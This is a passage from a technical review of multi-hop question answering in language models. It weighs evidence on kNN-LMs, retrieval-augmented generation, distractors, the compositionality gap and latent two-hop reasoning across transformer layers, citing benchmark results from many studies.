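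Some of the gains also came from irrelevant text. Llama 2 wrongly labelled as negative a film review that calls its subject "humorous, artsy, and even cute". It chose the right label when it used the mathematics store, because passages unrelated to the film happened to continue with words such as "positive" and "good". Geng and colleagues call this a coincidence.

The general store made almost no difference on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. This could be because almost three quarters of it was news and less than a quarter came from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia part had 140 million word pieces, about a twentieth the size of the full English Wikipedia that Khandelwal and colleagues used, so it probably lacked many of the facts the questions ask about.

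Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, largely removed that explanation by building a kNN-LM store from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia with about five billion word pieces. The scores are F1:

| Model | Test | No store | General store (Geng and colleagues) | Wikipedia store (Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 23.2 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Llama 2 | HotpotQA | 22.7 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
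| Llama 3 | Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3 | HotpotQA | 25.1 | 24.5 | not tested |
| Mistral | Natural Questions | 20.6 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Mistral | HotpotQA | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.2 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LMs hurt reasoning. Their HotpotQA results support only the weaker conclusion that kNN-LMs do not help, since no score changed by more than 0.7 points. Losses were larger on some other tests. With the general store, Llama 2's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 14.8 to 12.1, although the two other models' scores changed little.

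Wei and colleagues also trained a network of one billion weights to imitate the store's probabilities and averaged its output with the model's in the same way. This raised scores by about three points on HotpotQA and about four on Natural Questions. Because the gain was larger on Natural Questions, these results don't suggest that the network helps to combine facts. The comparison with the kNN-LM favours the network, because Wei and colleagues tuned λ for the network on each test but fixed it at 0.1 for the kNN-LM.

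The store can mislead a model on individual questions. One HotpotQA question asks which American character actor starred in the television series *Stargate SG-1* and was a guest in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. Llama or Mistral alone (the paper does not specify which) correctly answered Don S. Davis. With the store, the system answered Michael Shanks, because the retrieved entries came from passages about the *Stargate* cast and had next words such as "Christopher", "Jack" and "Michael". These entries matched the *Stargate* condition but not the *Twin Peaks* one.

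The store caused similar errors where there were no facts to combine. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone answered Tesco, but with the store it answered Asda, which had followed the words "Supermarket giant" in a news story. Asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson was older, it answered Terry Gilliam, who wasn't in the question.

### Two checks on the cause

A poor choice of λ could have caused these failures, since the value that minimises perplexity may not be best for question answering. Geng and colleagues therefore searched for the λ that gave the right answers the highest probability on a small set of questions from HotpotQA and from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. The search started at 0.5 and ended close to 0. Averaging raises a word's probability only when the store gives it a higher probability than the model does, so a best λ near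 0 means that the general store made the right answers less likely overall, whatever its weight.

For the other check, they gave the system an oracle store, built from the training and test questions together with their answers. The scores below match Llama 3's and are accuracy for OpenBookQA and F1 for the other two:

| Test | Perplexity, no store | Perplexity, oracle store | Score, no store | Score, oracle store |
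|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Geng and colleagues take the remaining errors as evidence that reasoning fails even when retrieval is perfect, and describe the result as an upper bound on the reasoning performance of kNN-LMs. But the store held the test question followed by its answer, so the system only had to copy the answer and had no separate facts to combine. The system also did slightly worse on Natural Questions, which mostly needs one fact, than on HotpotQA, so the number of hops cannot explain why both scores stayed below 50.

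The weighting and the scoring are more likely explanations. Even if the store gives the right word a probability of 1, a wrong word still wins at λ = 0.2 when the model's probability for it is more than 0.25 higher than for the right word. F1 also penalises extra words. If the reference answer is "Tesco" and the model writes "Tesco is the largest supermarket chain", it scores only 29 out of 100. OpenBookQA partly avoids both problems because the system only has to rank the options by probability, and the oracle store nearly solved that test.

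The division of the tests into memory and reasoning is just as doubtful. Geng and colleagues count sentiment, topic and entailment tests as memory tests, but these require pattern matching, not looking up facts. Natural Questions does require looking up facts, yet they count it as a reasoning test. Its scores barely moved even with the Wikipedia store, which added 0.4 points for Mistral and nothing for Llama 2. Some "memory" scores also fell sharply. Llama 3 dropped from 70.8% to 61.4% on an entailment test called RTE with the general store, and Llama 2 dropped from 64.2% to 50.4% at spotting partisan news with the mathematics store. The results therefore show that lower perplexity brought little improvement in either recall or inference, not that kNN-LMs succeed at recall and fail at inference.

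### Where the second fact would have to enter

The design of a kNN-LM still gives good reason to expect it to fail on multi-hop questions. Suppose the store contains the text "Steven Spielberg was born in Cincinnati", and the system has to continue "The director of *Jaws* was born in". It will retrieve the right entry only if the hidden state for the question is close to the one for "Steven Spielberg was born in". This requires the network to have already worked out that the director is Spielberg, which is latent reasoning. Otherwise the nearest entries will probably come from passages about *Jaws* or about other directors' birthplaces, much as the *Stargate* question returned passages about the cast. The passage that names the director can't help, because its next word is "Spielberg" and the system needs a city.

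The first fact would help if the model wrote it down. After "The director of *Jaws* is", the store could supply "Steven Spielberg", and after "He was born in" it could supply "Cincinnati". Each step would then be a one-hop lookup. Geng and colleagues gave the models no worked examples on HotpotQA, and in the cases they print, the models answer immediately. Their HotpotQA scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a kNN-LM would do if it wrote out its steps. They also caution that their findings may not hold for larger models.

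RAG puts the retrieved passages in the prompt, so the network can connect the passage about the film to the one about Spielberg, whereas a kNN-LM passes on only next-word probabilities. Using the same Wikipedia text, Wei and colleagues put the five best-matching documents in the prompt. Mistral's F1 on HotpotQA rose from 21.0 to 29.8, compared with a gain of 0.2 points from the kNN-LM. Llama 2's fell from 22.7 to 19.6, and its score on Natural Questions dropped from 23.2 to 14.6. Putting passages in the prompt can thus change the answers far more than averaging probabilities does, for better or worse. Geng and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, who found that retrievers often miss the statements an inference needs and that models struggle to use them even when the retriever finds them.

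## Retrieving passages once and reading them

In its basic form, RAG searches the store once, before the reader has written anything. A wrong answer can then occur because the search missed a needed passage or because the reader had all the needed passages and still failed. A better retriever can fix only the first problem.

### One search for two facts

An embedding model, a network trained to give related texts similar vectors, converts the question and each passage into vectors. The system usually scores a passage by the inner product of its vector and the question vector, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It then puts the k passages with the highest scores into the prompt.

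The score compares the question with one passage at a time, so a passage cannot rank higher because it completes another one. A crude version of the search, which counts shared words instead of computing inner products, makes the problem visible. In "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?", the words that matter are "city", "director", "Jaws" and "born":

| Passage | Shared words | Score |
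|---|---|---|
| Peter Benchley, who wrote the novel *Jaws*, was born in New York City. | Jaws, born, city | 3 |
| Steven Spielberg was the director of *Jaws*. | director, Jaws | 2 |
| The director Sidney Lumet was born in Philadelphia. | director, born | 2 |
| Steven Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. | born | 1 |
| The crew filmed *Jaws* on Martha's Vineyard. | Jaws | 1 |

With k = 3, the reader gets a passage naming the film's director but none giving his birthplace. The prompt also contains the birthplaces of two other people, one in a sentence about *Jaws*. Setting k to 5 would retrieve the right passage here, but a real store has thousands of passages about where someone was born, and they would all tie with it. An embedding model compares meanings rather than words, and it may have learned to associate *Jaws* with Spielberg, which would raise the score of the passage about his birth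 in Cincinnati. That will not help with a film its training text hardly mentions.

Facts are harder to retrieve at later hops. For each hop of the MuSiQue questions, Mo and colleagues had a language model judge whether the passages retrieved so far contained the fact that the hop needed. The model judged that they did for 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. Their retrieval system ran a new search for every hop, so a system that searches only once would probably do worse.

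Retrieving more passages also brings in more distractors. Zhang measured their effect on GPT-3.5 using 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, adding two distractors to the two needed passages lowered accuracy by nine points, and adding six more lowered it by only one more point. On EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions that can take many more hops, the same proportions of distractors lowered accuracy from 77% to 68% and then to 59%. Additional distractors therefore kept lowering accuracy on the longer chains, although a difference of a few points means little with 100 questions.

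### An early attempt to divide the blame

*Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022; final version 2023), the study Geng and colleagues cite on this subject, measured retrieval and reading separately. It is now dated because most of its reader models had only about 250 million weights.

BehnamGhader and colleagues tested five systems: kNN-LM, three systems built to answer questions from retrieved passages (REALM, FiD and ATLAS), and Flan-T5, a general instruction-following model, which they paired with the retriever Contriever. Their main test used EntailmentBank questions, each with up to 25 short statements, some needed for the answer and others meant to distract. One question asks what type of body Phobos is. The answer, a moon, follows from three statements: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a kind of planet, and moons orbit planets. A similarity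 search finds the first and may also return a statement about how Phobos got its name. The other two needed statements do not mention Phobos, so they score lowest.

In a test of search alone, each retriever was given the exact number of statements to return. Contriever did best, but only 47% of the statements it returned were the right ones. The figure for DPR, a widely used retriever at the time, was about 15%. The retrievers chose from at most 25 statements, whereas a real store can hold millions.

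In a test of reading alone, the readers received only the needed statements. They did much worse than when they received a single statement with the conclusion already drawn, such as "Phobos is a kind of moon". Flan-T5 was the best of the five at combining statements, but adding distractors lowered its score by 8.7%. With five statements retrieved by Contriever, its score was 28.6% lower than with the needed statements alone.

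The F1 scores in this study understate how well the readers did. BehnamGhader and colleagues checked 50 of Flan-T5's answers to questions for which it had been given the single statement sufficient to answer. They found that 32% of the answers were correct but scored low because of their wording, and that in 18% the model had ignored the statement. Larger models also did better. The version of Flan-T5 with 11 billion weights scored 51.8 with retrieved statements and 59.7 with the single sufficient one, so much of the shortfall from 100 was not caused by failure to combine facts.

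They then counted failures on 340 questions. Contriever missed at least one needed statement for 290 of them. Flan-T5 got 19% of those right, compared with 34% of the 50 questions where the search was perfect. BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that the retriever was more to blame, but the counts support the opposite conclusion at least as well. If perfect search had raised Flan-T5's overall accuracy from 21% to 34%, a gain of 13 points, 66% of the questions would still have failed because of the reader or the scoring. The 34% may be too high an estimate, since a search is more likely to be perfect when a question needs few statements.

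### When the prompt contains everything

To study reading failures in a working system, a researcher has to know which prompts contained enough information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. The definition does not depend on a reference answer, so it also applies to questions without one. For a multi-hop question, every link has to be present. If the question is where Bob was born, a context containing only the fact that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

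Joren and colleagues had the model Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human ones in 93% of 115 test cases. They then sorted 500 questions from each of MuSiQue and HotpotQA. The MuSiQue prompts contained the 20 paragraphs that come with each question, and the HotpotQA prompts contained five retrieved passages. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

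| Model | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

With sufficient context, the three larger models still failed on 17 to 26% of MuSiQue questions. Gemma, the smallest model, did almost as well as the others on HotpotQA but much worse on MuSiQue, a difference that Joren and colleagues attribute to HotpotQA's shorter prompts. In some failures, the passages contradicted the reference answer, so the model was not at fault. In others, the passages contained the necessary information but the model did not combine it. All of these models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

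The errors here can be divided between search and reading in the same way. On MuSiQue, 44.6% of the contexts were labeled sufficient, and weighting GPT-4o's accuracy by that share gives about 71% overall. If every context had been sufficient and GPT-4o had done as well on all of them as it did on the sufficient ones, it would have reached 83%. Better search would then recover 12 points, and the remaining 17 would be reading errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures are about 19 and 26.

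These estimates depend on the labels, which are questionable for MuSiQue. The 20 paragraphs include the needed ones by design, yet the labels mark more than half of the contexts as insufficient. This may be partly because some needed paragraphs do not quite state the fact. In one example from Mo and colleagues, the system retrieves the right passage, but it never names the character that the next step depends on. Gemini may also have failed to follow some of the longer chains. The 115 test cases came from other question sets, so the 93% may not hold for MuSiQue. If Gemini marked a context as insufficient whenever it could not follow the chain, the "sufficient" group contains mostly easy chains, and the readers' 83% is too high.

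The models also answered many questions correctly without sufficient context, partly by supplying a missing hop from memory. One HotpotQA question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model that answers correctly has recalled the role from memory. Retrieval can also make a model too likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and when the context was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

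Tests of models from 2025 give similar results. Mo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, and trained a small classifier to detect whether the passages for each hop contained the needed fact. The system answered 68.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly when the classifier found every fact, 52.9% when it found one missing and 8.5% when it found four missing. The classifier agreed with the language model that judged the passages only 79% of the time, so some questions lacked a fact even though the classifier found them all.

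How often the reader rather than the search is at fault depends on the counting method. Mo and colleagues report that for 27.3% of hops, the needed passage was in the accumulated text but the fact was not available to the reader. A stricter count, which checks the passages retrieved for each hop, gives 598 failures in about 6,400 hops, or 9%. On HotpotQA the stricter figure is 3.1%. Mo and colleagues' finding that nearly half of the failures lie outside the search relies on the looser count.

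### Distractors and written reasoning

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, measured how distractors affect models with about eight billion weights. For each of 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions, they gave the models the two needed documents, either alone or among 16 others. Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.5% of the questions correctly with the two documents alone and an average of 23.3% with the distractors, counting only exact matches with the reference answer. With a reader like this, a list of 18 documents produces more correct answers than a short, clean one only if it contains both needed documents at least 1.7 times as often.

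The position of the documents also mattered. Ministral 8B got 29.7% right when both needed documents were in the first third of the list, 18.7% when both were in the middle third, and 21.5% when one was in each. The mixed result is closer to the worse figure, which the researchers call the weakest link effect. Much of this effect follows from multiplying the chances of noticing each document, because the model needs to notice both. If those chances were independent, the mixed case would come to 23.6%.

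They also told the models which two documents held the answer. When both were in the last third of the list, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points, which suggests that the models had often overlooked evidence they could combine. The researchers acknowledge that the gain is an upper estimate of the effect of overlooked evidence, since the instruction also frees the model from considering the other 16 documents.

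In this test, distractor documents no longer hurt performance when the model reasoned in writing. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, did at least as well with reasoning on and 18 documents as it did with only the two it needed. On one of the two benchmarks, it wrote about six times as much text. It still made the errors it had made with only the needed documents.

Reasoning can also make reading harder. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave five open models of seven to eight billion weights, including Qwen3-8B, a long list of keys and values. In one task, the prompt named the key and the model had to copy out its value. In the other, a small two-hop question, the model first had to solve a mathematics problem whose answer was the key. The models solved the mathematics reliably but then copied the value much less accurately than in the direct task.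 They often wrote a wrong value even when Whitecross and Rahimi inserted the correct key and the exact text leading up to the value into the models' output.

In this task, the inference succeeded but the lookup after it failed. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text a model writes while reasoning adds further distractors. They trained models to mark the points where they needed evidence, and at those points a program restricted the output to exact quotations from the earlier text. With short lists, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the two-step task from 23.0% to 97.6%. The training included tasks of the same kind, so the gain may not be as large on ordinary questions, but the result shows that a small model can learn to avoid the error.

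A model that can find the evidence and answer each part of a question may still get the whole question wrong. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* reports that a model could answer both single-hop parts correctly but miss the two-hop question, at rates of up to 18%. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) proposes a general cause, arguing that a model can integrate only a limited amount of scattered evidence in one response and that the load grows faster than linearly with the number of hops and the length of the text. Small errors at each step add to the problem.

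Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on chemistry questions of one to four hops. Models that searched step by step did better than models given exactly the paragraphs from which the questions had been written, by as much as 25.6 points in one case. Models often failed to combine evidence even when they had all of it. Astaraki and colleagues list relief from context overload among the causes, but overload is unlikely, because the paragraphs for a four-hop question came to only about 750 tokens and included no distractors. The stepwise procedure also makes the model deal with one hop at a time, which may help whether or not it searches. A prompt with all the needed passages is therefore not an upper limit on what a system can achieve.

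### Gains from retrieval by type of question

Comparing questions with different numbers of hops shows more directly where retrieval helps. HybridRAG-Bench, which Lin and colleagues generate from recent scientific papers, allows this because each question comes with a known path of facts. A language model extracts a graph from the papers, whose nodes are things such as methods and datasets and whose links are the relations between them. A program picks a path through the graph, such as from A to B to C, and makes C the answer. A language model then uses the text behind each link to write a question that mentions A but not B. A further check removes questions that can't be answered from the path and the text.

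The set has six types of question. Some single-hop questions add a condition such as a date. Hard multi-hop questions follow paths through nodes with many links, where a search is more likely to return the wrong passages. Counterfactual questions change one fact on a path and ask what would follow, and open-ended questions call for a short explanation. For Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the percentages of correct answers on the 863 questions from papers on AI are as follows. "Graph method" is EvoReasoner, which follows links step by step and did best overall:

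| Question type | Number of questions | Written reasoning, no retrieval | One-shot RAG | Change | Graph method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 249 | 25.2 | 53.6 | +28.3 | 71.8 |
| Single-hop with condition | 139 | 29.4 | 67.6 | +38.3 | 75.5 |
| Multi-hop | 165 | 25.9 | 41.8 | +15.9 | 65.9 |
| Hard multi-hop | 149 | 23.8 | 29.3 | +5.5 | 53.5 |
| Counterfactual | 114 | 87.0 | 48.5 | −38.5 | 88.3 |
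| Open-ended | 47 | 50.6 | 85.1 | +34.5 | 90.8 |

On the AI papers, one-shot RAG helped about half as much with multi-hop questions as with single-hop ones, and hardly at all with hard multi-hop ones. The 5.5-point gain on the hard questions amounts to about eight questions, which could be due to chance. The gains also shrank in the other two fields. On governance and policy papers, they were 24 points for single-hop, 10 for multi-hop and 2.5 for hard multi-hop questions. In bioinformatics, they were 20 points for single-hop and 17 for multi-hop questions, with a loss of half a point on hard multi-hop ones. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model from 2025, gained 18, 12 and 1 points on the same three types of question about the AI papers.

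The formula from the first section suggests that this decline does not support the view that retrieval helps with recall and not with inference. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-72B got about a quarter of both single-hop and multi-hop questions right, so it could evidently guess or work out some answers from general knowledge. If it would get that quarter right anyway, retrieval gave it the answer to about 38% of the remaining single-hop questions. If a two-hop question requires this to happen twice, and the model always combines the facts correctly, retrieval should settle about 14% of the remaining multi-hop questions. The actual figure is about 21%. The calculation is rough, since two facts can share a passage, but it means that a smaller gain on multi-hop questions is not in itself a sign of poor inference, because missed searches would also produce it. Lin and colleagues chose the hard questions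 to make searches miss. They did not test the models with all the needed passages supplied, which would have separated the effect of missed searches from that of poor inference.

The graph method's 24-point lead over one-shot RAG on the hard questions should be discounted somewhat. EvoReasoner and the tool that built the graph come from the same 2025 paper, which Lin wrote with several of the same colleagues. The questions also began as paths through that graph, so a method that follows its links can retrace the path to the answer. Think-on-Graph 2.0, which comes from a different research group, uses both the graph and the text. It scored 44.7% on multi-hop questions, only slightly better than one-shot RAG, and 43.9% on hard ones, nearly 15 points better. So the advantage on hard questions does not depend on the researchers' own method, though it may still depend on their graph.

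Language models wrote and filtered the questions and reference answers and graded the results, and Lin and colleagues checked only a subset by hand. A faulty question affects every method that attempts it, so comparing two methods on the same type of question is safer than comparing one method across types. Measuring the decline in RAG's gains requires comparing across types, but each gain is a difference between two methods on the same type of question, and the decline appears in three fields and with more than one model.

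The counterfactual results are the least reliable. The model that wrote the reference answers was told to reason cautiously from the evidence and add no unsupported facts. A model without retrieval can match such an answer by reasoning in general terms, as Qwen2.5-72B did for 87.0% of these questions. Retrieved text describes what the papers found, not what would have happened otherwise, so a model that keeps to it may decline to answer. When Lin and colleagues gave models only the links next to the entities in the question, the models often replied "I don't know", and Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell to 8.1%. One-shot RAG probably suffered from the same effect. If so, its loss of 38.5 points shows that retrieved text made the model less willing to speculate, not that it reasoned worse.

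## Combining facts without written steps

A reader that answers right after reading the retrieved passages has to connect them inside the network, and a closed-book model that answers immediately has to do the same with facts from its own weights. How well either succeeds depends partly on the order in which the network performs its computations.

### Two lookups in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 32. Each layer takes one vector for every word piece and passes the updated vectors to the next layer. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier words to later ones, and then a feed-forward step updates each vector separately. Researchers have traced much of a model's factual recall to the feed-forward steps. If the vector at the word "*Jaws*" encodes the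 film, a feed-forward step can add that its director is Spielberg.

To complete "The director of *Jaws* was born in" correctly in a single pass, a network needs two lookups in order. Lower layers must get from the film to Spielberg, the bridge entity, and higher layers from Spielberg to Cincinnati. If a network identifies Spielberg at layer 18 but stores his birthplace in layers 10 to 16, no later layer can supply the city. Writing out the intermediate step solves this problem because the next pass reads "Spielberg" from the first layer up. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a model's depth as how far it can get in one step of computation, and compares written reasoning to a scratchpad.

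Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this account in *Hopping Too Late*. They took two-hop questions that a model got wrong, copied a vector from a higher layer back into a lower one and let the computation continue, so that the network could use its middle layers a second time. At least one such copy produced the right answer for up to 66% of the failed questions. This figure is generous because they tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair worked.

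An experimenter can also add the bridge entity directly to a model's internal activations. For example, a prompt may refer to the largest coral reef system in the world without naming the Great Barrier Reef. In *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, Sakarvadia (2024) added a vector for the missing name to the output of an attention layer partway through GPT-2, a model from 2019. Such additions raised the probability of the correct next word by up to 424%. This is a relative increase, and the starting probability can be very small.

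### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong as a whole, among those whose parts it answers correctly when asked separately. In the notation of the first section, the gap is roughly 1 − c.

"Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models" tested the GPT-3 family, which is now long out of date, on questions that combine common facts rarely found together. One example is who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it can answer each single question correctly. Larger models answered more of the single questions, but the gap stayed at about 40% at every size. Writing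 out intermediate steps narrowed it, as did Self-Ask, a prompting method described in the section on alternating reasoning with search.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, published counts from which one can calculate the gap for two later models. The questions come from MQuAKE, a benchmark with up to four hops. The figures are the percentages of whole questions that a model got wrong after answering every part correctly:

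| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, six billion weights (2021) | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| Llama 3, eight billion weights (2024) | 41 | 59 | 59 |

Llama 3 failed on 420 (41%) of the 1,029 two-hop questions for which it knew the individual facts. The four-hop results of Gu and colleagues, described in the first section, imply a gap of about 40% for models from 2026. The gap that appeared at two hops in Llama 3 therefore appears at four hops in the newer models, but the question sets differ too much to establish a trend.

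The measure can understate the gap, because a shortcut can produce a right answer to the whole question. It can also overstate the gap, because a model that recalls a fact when asked for it directly may fail to recall it inside a longer question. The measure then counts a failure of recall as a failure to combine facts.

### Facts held in the weights

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested for each of the two lookups separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They found substantial evidence that the models recalled the bridge entity internally, and this evidence was stronger in larger models. They found only moderate evidence that the models then used stored facts about that entity, and it did not grow with model size.

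*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) then tested models on queries chosen to rule out shortcuts. One query asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer "United States" without working out the year (the bridge entity) if her name and the country often appear in the same texts, or because that country is a common answer. The study therefore excluded queries whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, and cases that a model could guess. On the remaining queries, the best models combined the facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

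Invented facts allow stricter tests of latent reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts written in ordinary language. The models answered two-hop questions about these facts with high accuracy when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps, they could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model that has learned which programming language the fictional Kevin prefers may be able to answer a question about Kevin's preferred language. Success on such questions is clear evidence of latent reasoning, because no text about Kevin existed before the experiment.

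In *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues suggest why two new facts are harder to combine. They trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts and some of their two-hop combinations. Long after the network had memorised its training examples, it began to answer combinations it had not seen. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. The network could do this only with facts that had already appeared in other combinations during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the same in the 2026 experiment described in the first section.

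Wang, Yue and colleagues examined the network's internals and found that it does the first lookup in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones. A fact that appears in training only on its own is stored in the lower layers, where it can serve as a first hop but not as a second. To serve as both, it has to be stored in the upper layers too. This would also explain the results of Balesni and colleagues, if real facts that occur in many contexts are available in more layers than newly trained ones. Sharing weights between layers, which makes a fact stored once available in several layers, improved performance on the combinations the network otherwise failed.

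The same storage problem affects attempts to change what a model knows. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built MQuAKE to test whether changing one fact in a model's weights also changes its consequences. If an edit makes the model name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The editing methods of the time made models state the new fact but usually didn't change the answers that depended on it. An edit to one stored copy of a fact would miss a second copy in another layer, or a consequence that the model had learned as a separate fact. Correcting a passage in an external store avoids this problem, as long as the model combines the passages correctly.

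### A challenge to the layer-by-layer account

Liu and colleagues doubt that networks work through longer chains in order. They used a technique called Patchscopes, which takes a vector from one layer while the model reads a question, inserts it into a separate prompt and checks which names the model then produces. They applied it to MQuAKE questions that the models had answered correctly, and recorded the lowest layer at which each entity became readable. The table gives the averages for the first bridge entity, read at the last word of the question's subject, and for the final answer, read at the last word of the question:

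| Question | Llama 3, bridge | Llama 3, answer | GPT-J, bridge | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

With two hops, the bridge entity becomes readable before the final answer in both Llama 3 and GPT-J, as the layer-by-layer account predicts. With four hops, Llama 3's final answer becomes readable before the first bridge entity, which should be impossible if each lookup needs the result of the previous one. GPT-J's four-hop average does not show this reversal. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers loosely recall many related items at once, including the eventual answer, and that attention in higher layers then selects among them.

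Their explanation may be right, but shortcuts could produce the same pattern. MQuAKE does not exclude questions whose subject and answer often appear in the same texts, and in such cases the answer could appear early without any chain of inference. Looking only at correct answers makes this more likely, because guesses make up a larger share of correct answers as chains get longer. Liu and colleagues themselves find that early recall of the answer has a stronger effect in weaker models and on questions with more hops. The two-hop account still holds, but it is unclear how much of what they measured on three- and four-hop questions was inference.

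### Facts stated in the prompt

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) put every needed fact in the prompt and tested models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on one trillion tokens of filtered web text. Some were transformers, and the others used one of three "linear" designs, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size.

The test has seven sentences. Three give a person's year of birth, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more link new people to the first three, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to complete the seventh, "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. In a one-hop version, where the prompt stated the year directly, all 24 combinations of size and design scored at least 99.1%.

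On the two-hop version, every model except the largest transformers stayed within five points of guessing. The 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%. If a model makes the link with probability q and otherwise guesses, its score is q + (1 − q)/3, so 50% means it made the link about a quarter of the time. Adding 500 word pieces of unrelated Wikipedia text removed most of their advantage over guessing, although the same transformers could still find a directly stated year at least 99.5% of the time. Allen-Zhu also tried three worked examples in the prompt, other attributes such as cities, different wordings and hybrids of the two kinds of design, but none made two-hop answers reliable.

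This is close to the easiest reading task for a RAG system, since every needed fact is present and there are almost no distractors. A base model of this size would mostly fail it if it answered immediately. Allen-Zhu uses "base model" to mean a model trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns it into an assistant.

Transformers can learn to combine facts without written steps. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, a slightly modified transformer with fewer than 100 million weights quickly learned to do a synthetic multi-hop retrieval task almost perfectly when its training data contained plenty of examples. Models seem to learn the skill far more slowly from web text. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training, and argues that later training tends to sharpen existing abilities rather than add new ones.

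### What the largest models can do

Tests of the strongest commercial models give a very different picture. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and give the answer immediately. Most of the chains pass through a number, which makes it unlikely that any training text linked the start to the answer. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

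| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60 | 34 |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion with each extra hop, it would have answered about 19% of them correctly. If the network ran out of layers, that would explain the sharper drop. The drop also casts doubt on Llama 3's success on MQuAKE, where that much smaller model answered 41% of the four-hop questions whose parts it knew. Greenblatt's questions are more contrived, but shortcuts probably account for much of the difference.

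The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked as wrong any response that reported reasoning. Any reasoning that the service failed to report would have inflated the scores, and the unusual set-up may have lowered them.

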